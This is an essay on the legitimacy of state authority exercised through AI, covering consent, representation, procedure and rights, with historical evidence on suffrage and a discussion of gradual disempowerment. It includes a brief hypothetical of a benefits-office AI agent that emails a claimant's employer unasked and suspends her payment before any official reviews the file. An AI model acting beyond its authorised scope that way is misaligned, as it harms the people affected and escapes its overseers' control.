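# Consent, Representation, Procedure and Rights: The Legitimacy of Public Authority Exercised Through AI

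## Legitimacy and its four stabilisers

Political legitimacy is the rightfulness of political power. A state taxes people, imprisons some of them and pays money to others, and it claims a right to do so that even an efficient protection racket lacks. Philosophers ask what would make that claim true, while sociologists more often ask why people believe it and what happens to a government when they stop. Both literatures developed around states in which people made the decisions and carried them out. Government departments now use software for many of those decisions, and to understand how that affects the state's claim to rule, one needs to know what supported the claim before.

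### Power, authority and belief

*The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (Weber, 1922) defines power as the probability that someone can carry out their will despite resistance, whatever that probability rests on. Getting commands obeyed is narrower. Weber's example is a Bedouin chief who levies payments from passing caravans. The travellers obey him only because their route happens to run past his stronghold. Authority is narrower still, and exists where the members of a group are subject to someone's commands as legitimate commands.

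Philosophers tend to use "authority" to mean a right to rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) describes as a right to issue commands and possibly to enforce them. A state has "de facto" authority if it claims this right and enough people acquiesce, whether or not the claim is true. Public authority is the power of a state body, such as a tax office or a parole board, to make binding decisions about people and to enforce them. Calling this power authority does not settle whether the body holds it rightfully.

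Legitimacy has a descriptive and a normative sense, and a lot of confusion comes from switching between them. In the descriptive sense, which Weber made standard in social science, a government is legitimate to the extent that people believe it is. In the normative sense, it is legitimate if it has the right it claims, which opinion surveys cannot establish. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, a philosophical paper on automated decision systems, illustrate the gap between the two with Volkswagen and Enron, which the public thought upstanding until their misconduct came out. They expect software to widen this gap because people stop questioning systems they meet every day, computed results look objective, and vendors often keep the workings secret.

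Weber distinguished three pure types of authority by the beliefs that support them. Legal authority rests on belief in the legality of a body of rules and in the right of office-holders to issue commands under them. Traditional authority rests on belief that a tradition is sacred, and charismatic authority rests on devotion to an exceptional individual. A modern benefits office relies on legal authority. Claimants owe obedience to the rules, and they owe it to an official only within the limits of that official's powers.

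In *The Legitimation of Power*, the political theorist Beetham (1991) argues that power is legitimate when it "can be justified in terms of" people's beliefs. He called Weber's influence on the subject "an almost unqualified disaster", because if legitimacy were just belief, whoever managed belief best would be most legitimate, and the fall of the Eastern European communist governments in 1989 would be a failure of public relations. Under Beetham's definition, a researcher can assess legitimacy by comparing the rules with the society's values, without asking anyone whether they think the government is legitimate. In his example, British election results had drifted away from the parties' shares of the vote while the public's belief in representation had not changed, so on his account legitimacy was weakening before people complained.

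Beetham divides legitimacy into three levels, each of which can fail separately. First, those in power must follow established rules, which a coup breaks. Second, beliefs shared by rulers and ruled must justify those rules. This fails when a hereditary ruler governs people who no longer believe that those of noble birth have superior qualities. Third, the ruled must express consent through public acts such as voting or swearing an oath, and mass disobedience withdraws that consent.

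Beetham takes a middle position, in which the researcher judges a government, as a philosopher would, but by the society's own standards. The drawback is that power which conforms to bad local beliefs can count as legitimate, and anyone who wants to condemn it outright needs a standard from outside the society. The position is also easy to misread. The legal scholar Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, cites Beetham for the definition of legitimacy as a widespread belief that power is rightful, which is the view Beetham set out to refute.

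### What legitimacy is for

Philosophers who use the normative sense disagree about which problem legitimacy solves. For John Rawls, the problem was that citizens of a democracy coerce one another through the state and owe each other reasons for doing so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that political power is legitimate only when its holders follow a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as reasonable and rational people, could endorse.

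John Locke and, three centuries later, Joseph Raz started from authority instead. In Locke's state of nature, people already have authority over themselves, and a government acquires it only if they transfer it by consent. Raz explains authority in terms of reasons. A teacher who sets homework expects her pupils to do it because she said so, without weighing her instruction against their wish to play outside. An authority is effective if it gets people to act on reasons of this kind, but it is legitimate only if it actually changes what they have reason to do. For Raz, it normally does so when following its directives helps people act on the reasons that already apply to them better than they would by deciding for themselves (a test that a sufficiently accurate machine might pass). On this view, coercion is only a backup for people who don't act on the directive.

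Suppose a benefits office writes to a claimant demanding £1,800 back. A follower of Rawls asks whether the state may use the deductions and court orders that back up the letter. A follower of Raz asks whether the claimant should now regard herself as owing the money because of the letter. The office could fail Raz's test and still collect the money.

Legitimacy differs from justice on either view. Rawls held that institutions can be legitimate but unjust, because legitimacy demands less than justice does. A parliament that sets a benefit at a miserly level may still have had the right to set it.

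### Why belief makes an order last

Weber was interested in legitimacy largely because it helps explain why people follow rules. They do so from many motives, and in his discussion of legitimate order Weber ranked three of them by the stability they provide. An order that people follow from pure expediency is generally much less stable than one they follow from habit, and a habitual order is much less stable than one they regard as binding. He had in mind someone like the official who arrives at the office at the same time every day, partly from habit and partly to avoid the trouble that absence would cause. Those motives alone would leave the official free to stay at home now and then, but the official also has a sense of duty and would find it abhorrent to ignore the department's rules. Belief in legitimacy adds to people's other motives for obeying, and it still operates when disobedience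 would serve their interests.

Fear does not appear in Weber's ranking, but it fits under expediency, since a person who obeys to avoid a penalty is calculating and has no reason to go on once the penalty becomes unlikely. Beetham argues that a government without legitimacy can survive, but it has to coerce far more, which is expensive and leaves force as its only defence. The communist governments of Eastern Europe fell quickly once Mikhail Gorbachev had made clear that Soviet troops would not intervene. Even when rulers without legitimacy stay in power, people cooperate with them less well, just as a teacher whose pupils see no value in education spends the lesson keeping order.

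The ranking is open to question because Weber asserted it without measuring it, and because he wrote in the same chapter that self-interest in markets often produces regularities far more stable than norms and duties would. The two claims are compatible if the ranking covers only orders, in which people face rules that claim to bind them, and leaves out things like price-setting. Weber also allowed an exception where a ruler and his staff share an obvious interest against helpless subjects, as a chief and his bodyguard may. They can then drop even the pretence of legitimacy towards those subjects, though it still matters a good deal how the ruler justifies his position to the staff.

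With those qualifications, this report calls a practice a *stabiliser* if it supports a government's claim to rule and so makes obedience depend less on force. The definition concerns effects, so it includes rigged elections and sham hearings when they steady a government by persuading people of something false, which they can do for years. They give the government descriptive legitimacy but not normative legitimacy.

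### Four questions about one refusal

Suppose Marta, a warehouse worker, loses half her shifts and applies for help with her rent, but the benefits office turns her down. Besides saying that she needs the money, she might object on four grounds.

The question of consent is whether the people bound by a decision ever agreed to be governed by whoever made it. In the seventeenth century Grotius, Hobbes, Pufendorf and above all Locke made consent, rather than divine authority, the leading account of legitimacy. Philosophers have argued ever since about what counts as giving consent.

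Or she might ask who decided on her behalf and whether voters can remove them, which is the question of representation. Rousseau denied that anyone could represent another person's will, but modern states rely on representation anyway, through a chain of authorisation, the series of appointments and delegations that links a decision to the voters. Voters elect a parliament, parliament supports a minister, the minister runs a department, and the department employs the official who handled Marta's form.

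Procedure concerns whether the office reached its decision fairly. This includes whether someone heard Marta's side and gave her reasons, and whether she has contestability, the practical ability to challenge the decision and have it changed. Some philosophers hold that a fair democratic process makes its result legitimate whatever the result is. David Estlund objects that tossing a coin is fair too, so fairness alone cannot give democratic decisions their legitimacy. Those philosophers are mostly discussing how a community makes its laws, but Estlund's point also applies to how an office handled Marta's file, because a lottery among rent claimants would be impartial and still ignore everything she had to say about her rent.

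Her last question is whether the office has violated her rights by doing something to her that no government may do, however large its majority. Refusing her because of her religion would be an example. Even Locke did not think consent was enough, since he held that a government that suspended natural law would be illegitimate whatever its subjects had agreed to.

Consent, representation, procedure and rights are a convenient grouping of four traditions of argument, not an established list. Fossen (2024), in *Facing Authority*, observes that theorists have proposed standards ranging from order and stability to human rights, consent and collective self-government, and still disagree deeply about all of them. The four also overlap. An election is a procedure, a way of choosing representatives and, for Beetham, an act of consent. They can also conflict, as when an elected parliament votes to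 abolish a right of appeal.

### How the list compares with others

All four stabilisers belong mostly to legal authority, one of Weber's three types, and leave out the other two, tradition and charisma. This omission matters less than it seems to if Beetham is right that legality is not enough by itself, because rules need justifying too. Marta's four questions are largely about what would justify the rules and the people who apply them.

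Scholars of the European Union divide the subject differently. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from participation by the people, from output legitimacy, which comes from governing effectively for them. Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013), added throughput legitimacy, which depends on the efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness to consultation of the governing process between input and output. Consent and representation belong to input legitimacy, and procedure is close to throughput legitimacy. Rights do not obviously fit any of the three categories. Output legitimacy has no counterpart among the four stabilisers, because it depends on how well government solves problems, regardless of who decides or how.

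Schmidt also suggests that good results can make up for limited participation, and strong participation for poor results, but that a good process can make up for neither. An oppressive, incompetent, corrupt or biased process, she argues, discredits both. She is writing about public perceptions of the EU. If her point also holds for benefits offices, a fair hearing adds little to a government's legitimacy in the public's eyes, but the lack of one damages it greatly.

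Stone and Mittelstadt consider three possible grounds for legitimacy: consent, public reason (justifying power by reasons that no reasonable person would reject) and democratic authorisation, which gives each citizen equal influence over collective decisions. They are most hopeful about the last. They argue that much of the writing on automated decisions confuses legitimacy either with public acceptance or with fairness, accuracy, expertise and efficiency. They distinguish who holds power from how they exercise it and for what ends, and argue that legitimacy concerns who holds it. You may be kind, scrupulous and a far better investor than your friend, and still have no right to manage your friend's money. In the same way, a scoring model could treat rent claimants accurately and fairly even though nobody had entitled its vendor to choose the cut-off score. Writing about legitimacy in the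 descriptive sense, Abiri similarly warns that even a perfectly benevolent AI system could face a full-blown legitimacy crisis, because good performance does not guarantee that people will recognise its authority.

If the charge is right, it is a problem for procedure, which concerns how power is exercised. But Stone and Mittelstadt concede that officials who break the conditions attached to a power act outside it, and so illegitimately. On their account, then, an unfair procedure can take away the right to decide, even though a fair one cannot confer it. That is enough for procedure to count as a stabiliser, since a practice that stops a government from forfeiting its claim to legitimacy also supports that claim.

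### One claim, five kinds of software

Software could be used to process Marta's rent claim in at least five ways. The oldest is a program that applies fixed rules. An official types in her income and rent, and the program calculates the award from a formula in the regulations. Anyone with the regulations could check the answer by hand and spot any mistake the programmers had made in translating the formula.

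A learned score is harder to check. Developers train a statistical model on thousands of past claims, and the model gives Marta's claim a score, such as an 80 per cent chance that the office will overpay her. No legislator wrote a rule that leads from her shift pattern to that figure. The official sees the score and decides whether to demand more evidence.

With drafted text, a language model summarises her file and writes a refusal letter with reasons, which the official signs with or without edits. Whether those are the official's own reasons depends on how closely the official read the file. Lawyers and philosophers can call all three "assisted decisions", provided an official formally takes the decision on the basis of the machine's score, draft or recommendation.

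In an automated decision, nobody decides the case in any meaningful sense. The program refuses the claim and the letter goes out. The program may contain a fixed formula or a learned model, so this use overlaps with the earlier ones, but it differs from them because no official makes the decision. It also differs from machine execution, in which software puts a public decision into effect without an official having to act. For example, an official might refuse Marta's claim after an hour's thought and leave a payment system to stop her money overnight.

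The newest case is the AI agent, software that plans and takes a series of actions towards a goal with few step-by-step instructions. Suppose the office tells one to clear its backlog of rent claims by the end of the month. The agent requests Marta's bank records, emails her employer about her shifts, finds a mismatch, suspends a payment she already receives and books a review. Nobody told it to contact the employer. Marta now faces several small decisions, some of which took effect before anyone in the office had opened her file.

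In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Lazar (2024) asks whether software in such cases merely transmits power or has some of its own. He thinks a system that only applies pre-programmed rules may be just a tool, so that Marta is really subject to the people who installed it. But the system itself may exercise power if its behaviour comes from its own learning and it runs at a speed and scale that its designers and users cannot effectively control. An AI agent working through ten thousand claims a night is more likely to meet that description than a rent formula, although a department that can inspect the agent's work and switch it off has kept some control. Even if the agent has power in Lazar's sense, it does not follow that anyone gave it, or the firm that built it, the right to decide Marta's claim.

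## Why industrial states depended on their people

When the benefits office refuses Marta's claim, it relies on an official to handle her form, taxpayers to fund the office and police officers to remove her if she will not leave. The idea that rulers need such people, and that this need restrains them, is much older than the welfare state. In the eighteenth century, Hume's *Of the First Principles of Government* described it as surprising that the many submit so easily to the few, because "Force is always on the side of the governed". Hume's explanation was that people obey because of opinion. They think government is useful to them and that the people in charge have a right to power. He considered fear secondary, because a tyrant's own strength does not reach far and he can frighten a country only if others carry out his orders.

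Nearly two centuries earlier, Étienne de La Boétie, a French magistrate, had drawn the practical conclusion that a people can bring down a tyrant without fighting, just by ceasing to serve him. A tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, he argued, so he relies on some of his subjects to spy on and beat the others.

Hume recognized that a ruler needs some people's good opinion more than others'. He wrote that a Roman emperor might drive his harmless subjects like animals but had to lead his praetorian guard like men. A ruler can therefore depend on a few thousand guards and very little on everyone else. For dependence to protect someone like Marta, the state has to need something from people like her.

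### The argument, premise by premise

Industrial states needed a great deal from people like her, and many historians and political scientists have long thought this is why those states came to represent them. They argue that states need labour, taxes and soldiers, and that people can hurt rulers by withholding these. Rulers therefore concede votes, fair procedures and rights to keep the supply coming.

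The premise that states needed their people is the most secure. The historical sociologist Charles Tilly, in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), traced much of the modern state to war. Rulers who wanted to fight needed money and men, and where merchants held the money, rulers had to bargain with them. But rulers did not always bargain for what they needed. Tilly also described states, Russia above all, whose rulers took it from peasants by force, with the landlords' help.

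People can withhold labour by striking, taxes by evading them and military service by deserting, but their leverage depends heavily on how easily a ruler can punish or replace them. The Gulf monarchies rely on foreigners for most private-sector work but give them no vote, since employers can send a striker home and hire another. Slave societies depended on enslaved workers but conceded them almost nothing. Being needed seems to protect people only when they are also hard to coerce or replace.

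There is also a coordination problem, because one person's tax evasion does not trouble a treasury. The political scientist Margaret Levi offered a way round it with her idea of contingent consent. People pay taxes or accept conscription if they think the government is fair and believe that others are doing their share. A taxpayer in this frame of mind pays even when she could get away with not paying. If she learns that her rich neighbour pays nothing, she may start hiding income, and thousands of others may separately do the same. Unfairness can then cost the government money without anyone organising a revolt, and collecting by force instead would require far more inspectors. (Whether this sort of consent gives a government any moral right to obedience is a different question.)

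The exchange of votes for military service was unusually explicit in Canada in 1917. The government needed conscripts for the First World War, but conscription was unpopular. Parliament passed an act giving the vote to everyone serving in the armed forces, including nurses and soldiers under 21. *The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) treats the act as a case of this exchange.

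The final step, from costly resistance to concessions, is where the argument is weakest, because rulers can also repress. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, write the choice as an inequality. A ruling group that faces a serious threat of revolution prefers extending the vote to repression if

R > L / (1 − β)

where R is what repression costs each member of the group, L is what each member loses per period under democracy, and β is how much they value the next period relative to this one. Suppose each member would lose 2 units a year and β is 0.9. Democracy then costs each of them 20 units in all, and they concede only if putting down the revolt would cost more than that. Anything that makes repression cheaper makes concession less likely.

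The argument also fits poorly with the order in which rights arrived. In lectures in 1949, the British sociologist T. H. Marshall dated the formation of civil rights in England, such as personal liberty, property and access to the courts, mainly to the eighteenth century, political rights to the nineteenth, and social rights such as schooling and welfare to the twentieth. Courts were protecting some people's liberty and property long before the state wanted mass armies or taxed ordinary wages. These early rights may still have come from a bargain. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) cites Douglass North and Barry Weingast's argument that the seventeenth-century English Parliament served as a commitment to low taxes, but that bargain was with people who had property to tax. Labourers later used courts and procedures that others had won, so a right can spread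 beyond the people whose leverage created it.

### Fear of revolt

Acemoglu and Robinson ask why the rich in the nineteenth century let the poor vote, given that poor voters would tax them. In their model, the poor can threaten revolution only in some years. In a dangerous year the elite can offer them money, but everyone knows the payments will stop once the danger has passed. Giving the poor the vote solves this problem because they will still set the tax rate in quiet years.

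Oddly, the elite in Acemoglu and Robinson's model can keep the vote to itself if the poor are so well organised that they threaten revolt in most years, because that threat makes the elite's promise of further payments believable. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, got a welfare state before democracy.

Their evidence comes mostly from the political history of Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. Years of riots preceded Britain's Reform Act of 1832, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." The act raised the electorate to only 813,000 and left some 23 million people without a vote. In 1867, after an economic downturn and riots in Hyde Park, a second act raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. A third act doubled it in 1884.

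Four countries and some ministers' speeches can easily be chosen to fit an argument, so the larger statistical studies matter more. Aidt and Jensen used revolutionary events in neighbouring countries as a measure of how afraid elites were, since such events would have alarmed rulers and encouraged rebels at home. In Europe between 1820 and 1938, one additional event abroad was associated with a rise of two percentage points in the share of men who could vote and with 75 per cent higher odds of a suffrage reform. Countries already likely to reform may also have been more exposed to foreign upheavals, but unmeasured differences of that kind would have to matter 2.5 to 5.9 times as much as the measured ones to explain the whole result.

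Adam Przeworski's *Conquered or Granted?* (2009) uses data from the whole world since representative institutions began, and concludes that the poorer classes won the vote by fighting for it. His *Suffrage and Voting Secrecy in General Elections* (2010) reports that the yearly number of strikes, demonstrations and riots strongly predicts extensions of the vote to lower classes. That number is a rather imprecise test of Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, because it doesn't separate occasional threats, which should lead to votes, from constant ones, which should lead to welfare payments.

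*Conquered or Granted?* also disputes Acemoglu and Robinson's German example. Germany introduced a broad male franchise at unification, and Bismarck's insurance schemes redistributed very little. Acemoglu and Robinson reply in effect that the vote gave Germans little power, because landlords controlled rural voters and parliament could not appoint ministers. On balance, there is good evidence that unrest pushed elites towards reform, but much less that they reformed because they needed to make promises of redistribution credible.

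### Soldiers and taxes

Elites might also extend the vote to get new voters to contribute more to public goods, most obviously through military service. In *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform*, Cox, Fresh and Saiegh call explanations of this kind collective-action theories.

Ingesson and colleagues tested whether conscription led states to extend the vote, using data from 1817 to about 2000 on countries that had not yet given it to all men. These countries extended the male franchise 47 times in 1,371 country-years. The predicted chance of an extension in a given year was about 1.5 per cent without conscription, in war or peace. With conscription, it was 2.3 per cent in peacetime and 11.9 per cent in wartime. The study found no such effect on votes for women, whom these states did not draft in large numbers. This makes it less likely that some other feature of countries at war explains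 the pattern.

If rulers had mainly feared armed men, conscription should also have led to wider democratic reforms, especially when soldiers came home after a war. It did not, so Ingesson and colleagues favour the idea of an exchange. The sample of forty-seven events is small, and *Conquered or Granted?* reports that the size of the military "never matters" to suffrage reform. But both findings can be right if men gained leverage from being forced into danger and not from serving in a large peacetime garrison.

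The statistical work on taxation mostly concerns what happened after people had the vote. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, in *The Conscription of Wealth* (2010), compared tax changes in countries that fought in the First World War with those in countries that stayed out. Mass mobilisation was associated with markedly more progressive taxes. Without war, neither universal suffrage nor left-wing government was systematically linked to large increases in progressivity. They found much the same for inheritance taxes between 1816 and 2000. According to New Rambler Review's *Taxation as Compensation*, their later book shows that in 1900 the top income tax rate was on average lower in advanced economies with universal male suffrage than in those without it.

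This is awkward for Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which the purpose of the vote is to guarantee redistribution. They note that British taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 per cent in 1927, but the First World War fell between those dates. The findings fit the broader dependence argument better, since governments taxed the rich when they were asking poorer men to risk their lives. But Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, studied up to 18 countries and argue that mass warfare raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the resources to prevent it.

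### Rival explanations

Perhaps elites extended the vote because they came to think that excluding most people was unjust. This explains later reforms better than the first ones. Acemoglu and Robinson object that educated Europeans were reading Rousseau and Paine by the early nineteenth century, while Sweden and Germany democratised only around 1918. But Przeworski counts 94 countries whose first electoral rules gave the vote to all men or all adults by secret ballot, and all but three adopted those rules after the First World War. Many were newly independent states that never went through a long domestic struggle over the franchise. He suggests that by then "democracy" had come to mean at least a vote for every man.

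Party competition also explains some reforms. Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives passed the 1867 act after opposing a milder Liberal bill, which looks like a bid for new voters, although they lost the next election. Party competition explains women's suffrage better. Teele (2020), in *Women & the Vote*, finds that in 44 per cent of the countries that enfranchised women, they gained the vote gradually, after some men had it. In those countries, politicians in competitive systems supported reform if they expected women to vote for their party. Acemoglu and Robinson agree that the threat of revolution does not explain votes for women, so the strongest version of the dependence argument applies only to men's suffrage.

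Rulers also lose power by blundering, without meaning to concede anything. Argentina's junta invaded the Falklands in 1982, lost the war and handed power to an elected president the following year.

Political scientists call a state a rentier state if it gets most of its revenue from outside income, such as oil sales, and little from taxing its people. If dependence produces representation, rentier states should be less responsive, and many oil monarchies do give their citizens little say. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI usage, overstates the case when it claims that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Many live comfortably on public salaries and subsidies. The comparison concerns their voice in government, which also depends on the political institutions a country had before its resource income arrived. Norway had universal suffrage for half a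 century before it found oil, and it is still a democracy.

### When machines can do the work

By the mid-twentieth century, each of the four stabilisers worked through particular groups of people, who could in principle withhold their cooperation.

| Stabiliser | People who carried it | What they could hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Voters, taxpayers, workers, conscripts | Votes, money, labour, service |
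| Representation | Members of parliament, ministers, civil servants | Support for a government or work on its policies |
| Procedure | Caseworkers, tribunal members, jurors, judges | A signature, a finding or a verdict |
| Rights | Lawyers, judges, police officers, soldiers | Help with, or obedience to, an unlawful order |

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could loosen all of these ties without any machine seizing power. They distinguish two ways people keep a state roughly in line with what they want: explicitly, through actions such as voting, and implicitly, because the state relies on their work. They suspect the implicit way matters more, though it is easy to overlook because no state has ever done without human work.

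They apply this argument to taxes, security and law. If AI systems produce most of the output, the state can fund itself by taxing the profits and has less reason to educate people or keep them productive. If AI systems do the work of police and soldiers, a government worries less about antagonising the families it recruits from or about officials refusing orders. If AI systems draft and interpret the law, citizens may find it too complex to use against the state. Governments would have reasons to accept these changes, since rival states are automating, machines may cost less, and software that stays under control does not build its own power base.

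In the milder version of this future, elections continue and services may even improve, but the public has little influence on what the state does. In the severe version, people lose basic freedoms. Kulveit and colleagues offer mechanisms and historical analogies but do not measure the effect. Their argument also depends heavily on how completely AI replaces people, since a state that automates half its police still needs the other half to cooperate.

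Their case is strongest on repression. In Aidt and Jensen's inequality, automated surveillance and policing lower R, the cost of putting down a revolt. AI may also raise L, because a majority living without wages would presumably vote to tax the owners of AI heavily. On the other hand, owners in a vastly richer economy could give up a large share of their income and barely notice, so democracy would take little from them that they would miss. It is hard to predict which of these effects would dominate.

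The part about taxes looks less straightforward, at least in the medium term. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models the 27 countries of the European Union, where governments tax labour more heavily than capital, so automation shrinks the tax base by shifting income towards capital. In the benchmark scenario, automating more of the public sector increases the pressure on budgets in all but two countries, because the lost revenue outweighs the savings. If foreign investors own the new capital, some of the income is not taxed at all. The model assumes full employment and leaves out how governments would respond.

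Before a European government could fund itself from AI as Kuwait does from oil, it would need a way to collect the revenue. Until then, it would be short of money and might depend heavily on its remaining workers' taxes. It would also have to worry about investors who, unlike most warehouse workers, can threaten to leave.

### What leverage would remain

People whom the state no longer needed as workers or soldiers would still have votes, access to courts and perhaps property, such as shares in AI firms or a dividend from a public fund like Alaska's, which pays residents out of oil money. All of these depend on someone honouring them. A government that has lost an election has to leave office, and someone has to enforce a court's judgment in favour of a shareholder. Kulveit and colleagues worry that once people contribute less, the state has less to lose by taking such rights away.

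Control of chips and electricity is different, because whoever has it can physically stop the machines. Engin, Gordon and colleagues point out in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) that states already depend on computing power, data and networks that private firms control, and increasingly have to choose which foreign power's infrastructure to rely on. An automated state would therefore still depend on people, but on far fewer of them, including chipmakers, data-centre engineers and the staff of power companies. They would be in much the same position as Hume's praetorian guard. The government would have to keep them content, and everyone else would benefit only if these workers happened to care about them. Public ownership of data centres might help, but the government of the day would run them, so citizens would gain only if they could still vote it out.

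Much therefore depends on whether rights can outlast the bargain that produced them. The decline of mass armies has partly tested this. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), a study of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000, finds that railways made mass armies possible in the nineteenth century and that precision weapons made them less desirable in the late twentieth. The United States stopped drafting men in 1973 and France sent its last conscripts home in 2001, but neither country took the vote away from the men it no longer called up. Retired people are another encouraging case, because they do little paid work and no military service, yet governments still seek their support because they vote.

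These cases are weaker evidence than they look, because both countries still needed workers and taxpayers, who had retired parents and expected to retire themselves. No democracy has yet been able to do without nearly all of its people at once. Acemoglu and Robinson assume in their model that rulers cannot take the vote back, because doing so is difficult once parties have formed, but their own historical account includes a counterexample. France introduced universal male suffrage in 1849, disenfranchised 2.8 million men in 1850 and had a coup in 1851.

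French voters had had little time to organise by then, and rights may need time to become self-supporting. Degrave, Lopez-Peceño and Rozenas (2024), in *Peasants into Citizens*, a study of French local elections under the July Monarchy of 1830 to 1848, argue that voting rights themselves draw people into politics and make them better at mobilising. If that is right, people who have voted for a century are much harder to disenfranchise than people who got the vote last year. But they would still have to mobilise against a government that could watch them more closely than any before it and might no longer care whether they went on strike.

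## Consent: agreeing to be governed when machines decide

Taxpayers' contingent consent gives a government revenue but does not by itself give it a right to rule. Consent theorists in philosophy, who are interested in that right, would ask whether Marta ever agreed to let the people who run the benefits office govern her, and whether any such agreement covers a decision their software made.

Consent can be express, tacit or hypothetical. People give express consent in words, as an immigrant does by swearing an oath of citizenship. They give tacit consent by doing something, or by keeping quiet, where everyone understands that this counts as agreeing. For example, a diner who orders soup tacitly agrees to pay for it. Hypothetical consent is consent that people would give under some specified condition, such as being well informed and impartial, but have not actually given.

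### Locke's highway and Hume's ship

Locke (1690), in the *Second Treatise of Government*, required each person's own consent to government. Parents cannot give it for their children, because a grown son is as free as his father was. Very few people promise to obey a government, so Locke had to explain why everyone else should obey. He held that anyone who owns land in a country, takes "a lodging only for a week" or travels on its highways tacitly consents to its laws for as long as they stay. Only an express promise makes someone a full member of the society, and it normally binds for life. People who have made no such promise can give up their land and leave, which ends their duty to obey.

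Hume, in *Of the Original Contract*, replied that almost every government began in conquest or usurpation. He added that staying in a country can show consent only if people think they have a choice, and most think they were born owing allegiance. A poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages could not leave anyway. Hume thought that saying he consents by staying is like saying that a man carried onto a ship asleep consents to the captain's rule by remaining aboard, though he would drown if he left. Hume considered consent the best foundation a government can have, but he thought it hardly ever exists, so governments must also rest on something else.

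Simmons's *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979) sets out when silence counts as consent. If a chairman tells the board that he is moving next week's meeting to Tuesday and asks for objections, the members who say nothing have agreed. They know that he is asking, they have a definite moment in which to object, and objecting is easy and would do them little harm. By contrast, nobody asks a country's residents for their consent on any particular date, and they can refuse only by emigrating. Simmons concluded that few citizens have consented even tacitly.

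Simmons nevertheless kept Locke's requirement. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he separates showing that a state is worth having from showing that it has a right to a particular person's obedience, and he thinks only actual consent can establish that right. Since he also found that few people have consented, this implies that most states lack the right they claim over most of their citizens. Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, tries to rescue Locke by reading him as a lawyer would. On this reading, people give express consent mainly by seeking to vote, and tacit consent is a reasonable but rebuttable presumption of actual consent. But such a presumption is fair only if people can rebut it, and it is hard to think what Marta could say or file that the benefits office would accept.

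If using a road amounts to consent, then consent can hardly distinguish a government people should obey from one they should not. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin argued in *Obligation and Consent* (1966) that your obligation depends on whether you ought to consent to the government, not on whether you did.

Pitkin's version is the most favorable to automated decisions, since a quick and accurate benefits system might deserve consent that nobody had given. Simmons would answer that this makes the system worth having but doesn't entitle the office to impose it on Marta. Hypothetical consent can still rule out some systems. Suppose you had to choose an identity check without knowing whether your fingerprints were clear or worn smooth by years of manual work. You would probably insist on a second way to prove who you were.

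### Knowing, choosing and refusing

Actual consent counts only if people know what they are agreeing to, agree voluntarily and could really have refused.

Knowing does not require technical expertise. Patients consent to anaesthetics without understanding how they work. Marta would need to know that software is scoring her claim, what information it uses and what the office does with the score. The office could tell her all of this. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) takes a similar view of authorisation, which he regards as a collective relative of consent. He argues that a reasonably competent citizen must be able to tell whether officials are using their power properly, but that nobody has to explain every detail of the model. Lazar does rule out secrecy. He imagines a town that has a computer pick a hundred litter constables at random, tells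 only the people chosen and keeps no record. If one of them orders you to pick up a crisp packet, you cannot tell the constable from a busybody. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables any authority.

AI agents make the knowledge condition harder to meet. If Marta ticks a box that lets the office "process her claim", she probably expects someone to look at her bank records. If the agent also emails her employer, it does something that neither she nor the office expected. The office could list what the agent may do and ask her again before the agent does anything else, though this would give up some of the speed that made the agent attractive. Learned scores have a related problem, since Marta may agree in March to a model that the developers retrain in June.

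Consent is voluntary if nobody obtained it by threats, deception or pressure that a person could not reasonably resist. Consent given through public software tends to fail this condition for mundane reasons. Marta cannot submit her form without ticking the consent box at the end, and her rent is due on Friday. In Hume's terms, she does not imagine that the matter depends on her choice.

She also has no real option to refuse. Chung and Schiff (2025), in *AI and the Social Contract*, point out that Locke's tacit consent relies on a right of exit, which is worth little when people cannot take part in society without automated tax filing, digital identity checks or algorithmic welfare. But it may actually be easier to get valid consent to software than to government. Marta cannot easily leave the country, whereas the office could let her choose an official instead of the program. That would be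 a real option if the official took about as long and nobody treated her choice as suspicious. (Whether she could also sign away her right to a hearing, as people sometimes do in contracts, is a matter of procedure.)

No government could offer this choice in every case. Tax evaders would opt out of fraud detection, and few people think the police need a suspect's consent to investigate him. Asking individuals for consent makes the most sense for services they request, and the least when the state is enforcing duties they owe to others.

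### Fingerprints for grain

The claim that people have consented is hardest to defend when the service is food. India sells or gives subsidised grain to poor households through licensed ration shops. During the 2010s, governments there linked ration cards to Aadhaar, a twelve-digit identity number tied to fingerprints and iris scans. In many shops, a small device checks the customer's fingerprint against a central database, and the dealer normally needs a match to hand over the grain. Officials decided that people must verify their identity to get grain, and the device applies that decision. This is machine execution and not AI in the sense that matters here, because the device does not plan or judge anyone's need.

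In September 2017 an eleven-year-old girl, Santoshi Kumari, died in the Simdega district of Jharkhand. Chaudhary (2026) writes in the opinion article *Constitution Never Approved Algorithmic Governance* that she starved after the authorities cancelled her family's ration card because it was not linked to Aadhaar. State officials said at the time that she had died of malaria. The government defends the scheme more broadly by arguing that dealers and middlemen used fake and duplicate cards to steal grain meant for the poor, and that identity checks make this harder. The law also promises another means of identification to people who have no Aadhaar number. In 2018 India's Supreme Court largely accepted the government's defence and allowed it to keep requiring Aadhaar for subsidies, while recording an assurance that no deserving person would lose benefits because a check had failed.

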